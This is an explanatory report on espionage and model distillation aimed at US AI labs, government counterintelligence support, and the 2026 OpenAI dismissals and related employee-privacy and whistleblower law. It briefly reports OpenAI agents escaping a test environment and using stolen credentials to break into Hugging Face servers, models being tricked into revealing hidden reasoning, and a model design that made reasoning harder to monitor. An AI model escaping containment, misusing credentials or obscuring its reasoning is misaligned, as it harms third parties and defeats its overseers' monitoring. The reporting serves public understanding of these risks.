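The main reason to call it espionage is the deception. A company doing nothing wrong would have little need for thousands of false accounts. Kratsios also accused the groups of tricking models into revealing "proprietary information", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). AI companies often hide a model's full chain of reasoning from customers, partly because it is so useful for training a competitor, and tricking a model into revealing it looks a lot like industrial espionage.

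The counterargument is that most of what the distillers collected was not secret. The labs sell answers to anyone who opens an account, and OpenAI's terms have said that customers own the answers they receive. The same terms forbid customers to use those answers to build competing models, but on this view a customer who does so has only broken a contract.

Distillation is also a normal technique. AI companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and researchers distil other people's models for legitimate work, as the three agencies acknowledged. Johnson points out that the American labs face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations who say the labs trained on their work without permission. A company that trains on other people's writing is in an awkward position when it objects to others training on its model's output, but that doesn't excuse using false accounts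 to get it.

Some accusers use both descriptions. In written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, Yusuf Mahmood said Chinese companies were stealing American capabilities and, in the next sentence, that they were violating the labs' terms of service.

The Chinese government's role matters for the more serious charge of economic espionage. According to Johnson, the agencies believe Beijing tacitly encourages distillation but does not direct it. Prosecutors failed to prove the necessary intent even against Ding, who had copied confidential files.

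Most distillation is therefore better described as breach of contract, often with fraud. "Espionage" fits the extraction of hidden reasoning or other confidential material. The distinction makes little difference to a lab's lost sales, but it affects who should respond. Lawyers and the staff who manage customer accounts should handle a breach of contract, while espionage would justify involving counterintelligence staff and the FBI.

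### What the labs can do about it

The teams can look for suspicious customers, but these are hard to identify from a single account's activity. Anthropic's figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, or seven or eight a day if spread over three months. Many legitimate programmers send more than that in a morning. The company therefore has to find what thousands of accounts have in common, such as how they pay or the kinds of questions they ask. Threat intelligence staff are good at this because they already track groups of hackers the same way.

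OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun to share what they find, according to *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026). They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Sharing should help, because a distiller can otherwise carry on at another lab after one closes its accounts. DeepSeek allegedly used models from four companies. The labs have to share quickly, though, because a distiller keeps the answers it collected before its accounts were closed.

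Stricter checks on new customers would make fake accounts more expensive to create, but they would also annoy honest customers and drive some of them to competitors, including the Chinese companies the checks are meant to stop.

A lab can go further and refuse to sell a model to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, mainly because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. This also meant Anthropic had far fewer customers to monitor for distillation. But outsiders connected with a group on Discord, a chat service, got access to Mythos using what Fortune (2026) described as a mixture of insider access, automated web searches and ingenuity.

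## What does the US government do, and what is left to the companies?

Only the government can tap a suspected spy's phone, arrest him or look him up in classified reports, while only his employer can search its own logs whenever it likes, order him to an interview and cut off his access the same afternoon. Most espionage cases need both, so a lot depends on how well the government and the company communicate. Since June 2026 the Trump administration has offered AI companies more help, but participation is voluntary and there is little public evidence of the results.

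### Who can do what

| Task | Government | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Tap a private phone | Yes, with a court order | No |
| Arrest a suspect | Yes | No |
| Read classified reports | Yes | Only cleared staff whom an agency decides to tell |
| Search the company's logs | With the company's consent or a legal order | Yes |
| Interview an employee | Yes, but he can refuse | Yes, and it can usually dismiss him for refusing |
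| Withdraw access to files | No | Yes |

To tap a suspected spy's phone, the FBI normally applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The FBI must show probable cause to believe that the person is working for a foreign power. An employer's hunch isn't enough to meet that standard, but its logs may help the FBI do so.

The OpenAI case followed this pattern. The company found the recorder and the camera footage, and the FBI made the arrest. Prosecutors are also looking into hundreds of audio files on Abdulrahman Alfozan's computer and say that what he intended to do with them "remains under investigation", according to IANS. If the computer was his own, OpenAI could not have opened it without his permission.

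Working closely together can also damage a case. The Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private employers. But if an FBI agent asks a company to search an employee's desk, a court may decide that the company was acting for the FBI and exclude any evidence the agent would have needed a warrant to collect. Security managers who used to work for the FBI need to be especially careful, because a favour for an old colleague could get evidence excluded.

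### How a warning gets through

A company that suspects a spy can call the nearest FBI office and hand over its evidence, but it is much harder for the FBI to pass warnings to a company.

If the NSA intercepted a call in which a foreign intelligence officer mentioned a new contact at an AI lab, its report would be classified, because anyone who read it could work out whose phone the NSA was listening to. The NSA would pass the report to the FBI, which would have to decide whether to tell the lab. The FBI could show the report to someone there with a security clearance, or write an unclassified version that leaves out how the government knows. From that version, the lab might learn only that a foreign service is interested in its chip engineers.

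Even a full warning is awkward to act on. The lab's security chief may know the engineer's name but not be allowed to tell the personnel department why she wants him off a project. She then has to search the company's own logs for evidence she can share, and there may be none if he has only had a few friendly dinners.

US intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people whom someone plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap. The 2015 directive behind this duty doesn't cover recruitment by spies or the theft of secrets, so the agencies have much more discretion about warning a company. A counterintelligence expert asks why the FBI and CIA did not stop Jensen Huang's entanglement with a suspected spy in *Congress ignoring biggest question in the Trump pal scandal* (Alternet, 2026, first published by The Conversation). One reason may be that no rule clearly required them to warn him.

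### The strike force of 2023

The government was warning AI companies about theft before the recent wave of counterintelligence hiring. In 2023 Paul Nakasone, who then ran the NSA and now sits on OpenAI's board, told a House committee that the agency had urged several companies to secure their AI technology. He said the technology would be "a target of our adversaries", according to Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* (2023). The government can easily give general advice like this because it reveals no secrets, but it doesn't help a company identify which of its engineers is a security risk.

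The Disruptive Technology Strike Force went further, because it could bring criminal cases. The Justice and Commerce departments created it in early 2023, under President Biden, to fight technology theft. It had charged 25 cases by the end of 2024, or about one a month, according to the New York Times report that IANS summarises. IANS calls this a 50 percent increase but doesn't give the baseline. The strike force covered more than AI, so the number of AI cases may be much smaller.

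Six people told the Times that the Trump administration later disbanded the strike force. Prosecutions have continued without it, including Leon Ding's trial and the case against Alfozan. Disbanding it may have hurt cooperation between the two departments more than it hurt prosecutions, and that cooperation matters because the same foreign buyer might want both stolen chip designs and smuggled chips. But nobody has published a comparison of cases before and after the change.

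### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which is mostly about getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. One paragraph deals with protecting the companies that develop the AI. Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies.

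These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, practice attacks on AI systems, joint security research and better protection for data centres. The agencies may also give AI companies the kind of technical support that defence contractors already receive. The memo also mentions distillation. Three months later, the NSA and FBI formally accused six Chinese companies of it.

The agencies may also help with vetting staff, which could be the most useful part of the offer. A company can check an applicant's degree and criminal record, but it can't check whether the applicant's name appears in an intercepted message. The memo doesn't say what the agencies would tell the company. Approval might mean only that the agencies had no information on the applicant, and a rejection without reasons would be hard for the company to explain to the person it turned down.

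The FBI is mainly responsible for catching spies inside the United States, but it is not on the list of agencies that must develop these partnerships. It may still take part, because it is one of the agencies that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) lists the FBI among the agencies that should build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, but the memo uses that phrase in a passage about giving officials faster access to the best models.

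The memo commits the government to little. The partnerships "may include" each kind of help, the work depends on available funding, and no company can sue if the help never arrives. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that the effort is voluntary for companies as well. The memo also doesn't require the agencies to announce any partnerships, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they met the October deadline.

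### What Congress heard

The House Intelligence Committee discussed the subject on 21 July, at a hearing about new threats 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under President George W. Bush, said that a Chinese intelligence officer today would be "looking at frontier model companies". He wanted the government to rethink counterintelligence because it no longer holds all the important secrets, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

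H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, called Washington "extraordinarily negligent" on counterintelligence and said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies (Mack, 2026, *US counterintelligence ‘way behind,’ post-9/11 record ‘extraordinarily negligent’*). The period he criticised includes his own time in the White House, which makes the remark harder to dismiss as partisan.

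Defense One reports that the White House, in recent executive orders, told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies. It had not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI, even though NSPM-11 was already in force.

House Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford called for stronger partnerships with private companies, along with "rigorous oversight" and safeguards for civil liberties. He said the United States must not copy the surveillance systems of authoritarian states, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). The committee also approved an intelligence bill with counterintelligence reforms that month, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), but the vote did not make the bill law.

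Six days before the July hearing, the committee held another on what individual states were doing, citing "significant gaps in the federal counterintelligence posture" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). States can help with local policing, as an officer did when a Palantir employee was followed home. But Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said at the July hearing that many states are poorly equipped to track Chinese spying.

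### What David Feith proposes

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, testified at a later hearing, in the same week that the House Intelligence Committee released its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), dated 31 August. According to the committee, Crawford asked at the hearing whether the agencies were failing to adapt because "parochial agency interests, not national interests, determine strategy".

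Feith complained that a start-up can become important to national security within months, and that the government has no systematic way of noticing. It often finds out only when the company wins a defence contract or discovers a break-in. He uses the term "counterintelligence threshold" for the point at which a company becomes worth spying on, and wants the intelligence agencies to lead a joint effort to identify companies that cross it.

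The government would then offer such a company a named official to call, better threat intelligence, a voluntary security assessment, and advice on insider threats and foreign investors. It would impose stricter duties only if the company later received classified information, a sensitive contract or other government access. This seems sensible, because few founders would call the FBI about a strange approach if they expected months of paperwork to follow.

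Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia crossed any such threshold long ago. Feith wants a lasting agreement between the government and the leading AI labs. The government would provide warnings, vetting and help with incidents, and the labs would meet "serious standards" for monitoring, control of the most powerful accounts, suppliers' security and responding to break-ins.

He doesn't say in detail what those standards would be or who would enforce them. If labs had to meet them before receiving any warnings, a lab might be left without help when its security was weakest. It would be safer to send urgent warnings to every lab and require the standards only for more sensitive intelligence.

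### The Super Intelligence Force and the task force

On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to guard against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminal groups and others, according to IANS. Its relation to President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is unclear. On 13 October, in the department's announcement of Alfozan's arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had praised Trump for creating that Force.

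Three weeks before the Justice Department announced its task force, Clayton spoke of the Force as already existing, which suggests that the two are separate bodies. The task force could be the department's part of a wider effort, but neither IANS nor Clayton's statement confirms this.

The similar names are weak evidence of a connection. According to headlines and captions on the Nextgov page that carries DiMolfetta's article, Trump held a meeting with technology executives about "super intelligence" on 29 September, and the State Department then ordered that the phrase be used in all its official communications. Any new government body concerned with AI was therefore likely to have those words in its name.

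It is also unclear whether the task force will do much to protect AI companies from spies. Stopping criminals from using a model to write malicious software is different from stopping someone from stealing the model, although a single case can involve both if a foreign state steals a model to use in cyberattacks. Based on its published purpose, the task force is not an obvious replacement for the strike force.

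### Is the help one-sided?

DiMolfetta reported on 11 November that some executives say the help they get from military investigators often goes only one way. The investigators respond that they are helping companies guard against foreign spies.

Both could be right. An investigator might use a lab's list of suspicious web addresses to find the same hackers in an aircraft manufacturer's network and stop them there. The lab might never hear that it had helped, because the other company's break-in is confidential and the intelligence about the hackers is classified. It would then seem to the lab that it had shared information and received nothing in return.

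Some of this is unavoidable, but agencies could at least tell a company whether its information was useful and whether it should keep looking. Companies also withhold information. OpenAI did not tell the police about the hacker who got into its staff forum in 2023, so any clues that would have helped another lab stayed inside the company.

A shortage of investigators would make the problem worse, since agents with too many cases have little time to call companies back. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, said in November 2025 that American counterintelligence capacity "is eroding" because the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had shifted their priorities. This is an outside judgement, and checking it would require figures for how many agents worked on the FBI's counterintelligence squads before and after the shift.

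In July 2026 the FBI announced 113 arrests of foreign spies, according to Legis1 (2026). That figure does not show how much the FBI does to protect companies, because an agent who spends a year persuading them to secure their files properly may make no arrests.

### Did the administration show little interest?

The New York Times said in a subheading that the Trump administration "showed little interest" in the threat, according to IANS. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American research and technology.

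The criticism that the government lacks interest fits 2025 better than 2026. Semafor's *US companies are still targets of China espionage, court developments show* (November 2025) said that the administration's focus on trade had distracted Washington from Chinese espionage, and ITIF made a similar argument that month. Since then, the White House has issued NSPM-11, and the government has imposed sanctions over the Google theft and set up the new task force.

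But the official's reply, as IANS quotes it, doesn't explain why the administration disbanded a group that was bringing about one case a month. Some of the administration's other policies may also work against its stated aim. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told the July hearing that the administration was wrong to ease limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Buchanan may be inclined to defend Biden's policies, but a thief who steals a model does need chips to run it.

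### What would companies give up?

A company that sells AI to the national security agencies must give up some control over its product. Under NSPM-11, the agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system their missions depend on. The company also can't make major changes to the system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies.

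The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as a requirement to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The memo's wording is less direct. A company would clearly break the rule by turning off a model during a military operation, but less clearly by refusing, before signing a contract, to allow a particular military use of its model.

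These conditions apply to contracts, not to security help, so a lab could in principle accept warnings about spies without selling the government anything. But the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence are involved in both, so a lab fighting the Pentagon over a contract might have to ask it for help with a spy. The memo partly allows for this by letting an agency head keep a contract going for up to a year for purposes such as sharing threat intelligence.

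Security help from the government has drawbacks. If NSA staff practise breaking into a lab, they will learn where its defences are weakest, and the lab has to trust them to keep that secret. Foreign customers may worry that the NSA can see their data, even if it only tested the lab's defences. A lab that asks for help with vetting may have to send the agencies the names of its applicants, including people it never hires.

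## What do these programmes mean for employees?

An engineer who copies internal documents and messages an outsider about them may be a spy, a reporter's source or a whistleblower. Monitoring software raises the same alert for all three, and her employer decides which she is. The employer has a conflict of interest, because a whistleblower's documents usually concern its own mistakes. OpenAI dismissed five researchers after leak inquiries in 2024 and 2026, and four of them have publicly disputed its account.

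### The 2023 break-in and the 2024 dismissals

OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets, because someone had broken into its staff forum in early 2023. Executives told the board about the break-in but not the public, The New York Times reported in July 2024.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on an OpenAI safety team, sent the board his memo on the threat of espionage after what he called a major security incident. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says HR gave him an official warning for doing so and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was "racist and unconstructive".

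In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what the two had leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

He also says that investigators questioned him at length about his views on safety and security, his team's "loyalty" to the company, and what he did during the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI treated any concern as a threat. The questions went well beyond a leaked document, but only Aschenbrenner has described them publicly. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and that it had told the board about the forum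 break-in before he joined.

Both explanations may be partly true. Aschenbrenner admits sharing a document, and a company that already found him troublesome may have been less willing to let him off with a warning. Two years later OpenAI was advertising for investigators with counterintelligence experience, so it seems to have come to share his view of the threat.

### The dismissals of October 2026

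The second dispute grew out of a safety failure that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

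On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, had a design that made its reasoning harder for people to follow. This raised a safety question, because researchers read a model's reasoning partly to check whether it is planning something harmful. The article also led OpenAI to suspect that somebody had leaked details of the design.

Later that month, OpenAI's security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. They asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company suspected the three of passing details of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an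 outside safety group. It reportedly found that they had set their messages to him to disappear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder, was arrested eight days later, not a few weeks earlier as Free Press Journal reports. OpenAI found the recorder only at the very end of September, so the discovery probably doesn't explain why security staff wanted to see the phones.

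The researchers have each described the reason they believe they lost their jobs.

| Researcher | Reason, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He consulted his managers and removed sensitive details first |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it |

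Wang says the executive's emails appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them from her own. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on 8 October, says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny being The Information's source. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

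OpenAI gives a different account. A spokesperson said its investigation "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The day after the researchers published their letter, the company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not specify them.

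An employer may have good reasons to withhold details, such as a possible lawsuit or the risk of drawing more attention to the leaked information, but without them outsiders can't judge whether the violations were serious. The disappearing messages don't help much either, because a leaker would want them but so would anyone who worries about losing a phone. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researcher can prove what they contained.

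The two sides may disagree more about what the rules were than about what happened. Korbak and colleagues say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, so he did share some material. They also say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. OpenAI calls the same policies "clear". A judge or an outside reviewer could compare the policies with the surviving messages, but the public has seen neither.

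Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also said two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives allegedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. It is unclear whether either of the two was among the three fired.

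The lawmakers want Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to Constantin. Such a promise would need limits, since a spy could also call a stolen test result "safety information".

### Whom can an employee tell?

Whether the law protects an employee depends mainly on whom she tells. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers staff at the leading AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report breaches of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An older state law covers other employees only if they reasonably believe the company is breaking the law.

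| Recipient | Protection for an employee in California |
|---|---|
| State attorney general or a federal authority | Strong, if she reasonably believes there is a serious danger or a breach of the law |
| Her manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Similar |
| Her own lawyer | Federal immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to report a suspected crime or other breach of the law |
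| An outside safety group | Little, unless the company has given permission |
| A reporter | Little, except on matters such as pay and working conditions |

An employee therefore has strong protection if she takes a warning to the attorney general, but very little if she first asks an independent expert whether the warning makes sense. The three OpenAI researchers are roughly in this position. Their contacts with METR and Redwood Research would probably not count as protected reports. What Balesni told board members and senior executives might count, if it concerned a serious enough danger. In their letter, the three did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a whistleblower law or ask for their jobs back.

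If an AI company fires someone who has made a protected report, the 2026 Act requires the employee to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. This rule helps whistleblowers because a company that searches months of someone's messages will often find some breach of policy to cite.

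Large AI developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, but the public doesn't automatically see those reports. This partly supports the argument in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR published a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in, but only because OpenAI let it investigate.

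### May an employer search a personal phone?

An employer can search its own laptops almost freely, but it has no right to seize an employee's own phone. California law also bars employers from demanding access to personal "social media", which it defines to include text and instant messages. The law makes an exception for content that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation, but the employer may use that content only for the investigation or related proceedings.

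OpenAI's request to see Signal chats could therefore have been lawful if it had good grounds to suspect the three and looked only at relevant conversations. Whether OpenAI met those conditions is not public. An unlocked phone also contains messages to doctors, lawyers and relatives, and perhaps to a regulator. An investigator looking for something else may see a protected complaint and can't then forget it.

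Employees can refuse to let the company inspect their private phones, but few will feel free to do so when a security officer asks in person. Those who use a private phone for work email may also have signed a policy that allows the company to inspect it. Staff who want to keep work and private data apart need a separate work phone, and the company should pay for that phone if it wants to inspect it.

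### Lie detectors and financial checks

Michael Evanoff, Verkada's security chief, recommends lie detector tests as part of vetting, but the law would make them hard to introduce. A federal law of 1988 lets a private employer request a test while investigating a specific loss, including one from industrial espionage, if it reasonably suspects an employee who had access. The employer must first explain its suspicion in writing, and it can't dismiss the employee for failing or refusing the test without other evidence. California also forbids employers from requiring a test, though they may ask for one after telling the employee in writing that she can refuse. Federal agencies can test contractors' staff in some national security work.

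The companies lose little from these limits, because lie detectors are poor at finding spies. In 2003 the National Research Council, an American scientific body, considered a workforce of 10,000 people that included ten spies. It estimated that a test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 honest people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying for Moscow.

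Financial checks are easier to defend. California stops most employers from using credit reports but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, an exemption that would cover much of an AI lab's staff. Under federal law, the company needs the employee's written permission to buy a report and must show her the report before using it against her.

A credit report can show missed loan payments, but not cash or a foreign bank account. The man accused of following Palantir employees allegedly received cash, and the fake consultancies paid partly in cryptocurrency, so a credit check would probably have missed both kinds of payment. Credit checks could also make recent immigrants look suspicious, because they often have short credit histories for innocent reasons.

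### Does it make sense to suspect foreigners?

The security argument for looking more closely at foreign staff is that some governments have power over their own citizens that they don't have over Americans. A Chinese law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and an employee in California may have parents in Shanghai. Chinese officials do use families to put pressure on people abroad. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted participants in a campaign to force a New Jersey man to return to China. The campaign included flying his elderly father to the United States to pressure him. It was not aimed at technology, but the same kind of pressure could work on an engineer.

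The US Justice Department has already tried concentrating on one country. It began its China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft. It brought some strong cases, including that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft engine technology.

But prosecutors also charged academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese jobs or funding, and several of these cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the Initiative's cases in late 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and only about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because many defendants were in China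 and never faced trial.

The department ended the Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said prosecutors had acted on genuine security concerns but the programme had created a "harmful perception" of bias. In a survey from around that time of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share may be lower. In September 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to set up a similar programme, but it did not become law.

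AI labs have more to lose from such fears than most employers do. In 2022, 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States, according to MacroPolo, a think tank. Seven of the first eleven researchers Meta named to its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were born in China.

So far, most established researchers seem to have stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been working in the United States in 2019 were still at American institutions. That count leaves out younger people who decided not to come. Anthropic lost a researcher it had wanted, Yao Shunyu, to Google DeepMind, another American company, in 2025. He attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's description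 of China as an "adversarial nation".

Nationality is also very weak evidence that someone is a spy, because of the same base-rate problem that affects alerts. Even in a disastrous year, when two of a company's 1,000 Chinese employees were spies, the chance that any one of them was a spy would be only 0.2 percent. A company that focused on Chinese employees would also miss people from elsewhere. The engineer accused of hiding the recorder at OpenAI is Saudi, and Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, was born in Chicago.

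Federal law generally forbids employers from treating staff worse because of their national origin. The law makes exceptions for jobs that require a security clearance, and export rules can restrict which foreign citizens may see certain technology. Companies sometimes apply those rules too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using export controls to justify extra document checks on some immigrants. A lab would run a similar risk if it barred Chinese-born permanent residents from a project that the rules allow them to join.

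Treating foreign staff as suspects may also make spying harder to detect. An engineer whose parents have received a threatening visit will be less likely to report it to a security team that already distrusts her. The company could offer her a confidential adviser and a temporary move to less sensitive work on the same pay, with the right to return.

### What safeguards would help?

Written limits on inquiries would probably do the most good. Before looking at anyone's messages, an investigator could record the suspicion, the dates and accounts to search, and the name of a lawyer who approved it. The investigator would need new approval to pursue something unrelated. OpenAI's 2026 inquiry reportedly began with a news article and ended with, among other things, an email that Wang had opened by mistake. These limits might occasionally let a guilty person escape, but they would stop an inquiry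 into one leak from becoming a search for any reason to fire someone.

Clear rules for outside work would prevent some inquiries from starting. Korbak and colleagues want OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Such rules would also help the security team. If staff had to log approved conversations with METR, an unapproved one would stand out.

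California's 2026 Act already requires the largest AI developers to let the staff it covers report dangers anonymously through an internal channel, and to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. But if the security team can read the channel's logs, it may be able to work out who used it. To reduce that risk, an outside firm could run the channel and report directly to independent directors. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for an anonymous route outside the company as well, to regulators and an independent expert organisation.

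Appeals are harder to design. A dismissed employee needs to know the accusation to answer it, but the details could show a real spy how the company caught him. If the first clue came from a classified government warning, the company may not be allowed to reveal it. The company can cut off an employee's access at once and keep paying them while someone outside the security department reviews the evidence. These companies pay their investigators up to $500,000 a year, so a few weeks' salary is a small expense.

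Background checks should depend on what a person can access. If 50 people can copy a model's weights, all 50 could undergo the same financial check and have to disclose paid outside work and close foreign contacts, wherever they were born. The burden would still be unequal, because people with families abroad would have more to disclose. But an American engineer with an undisclosed consulting job would face the same questions as a Chinese one, and a researcher with no access to the weights would not have to disclose her finances.
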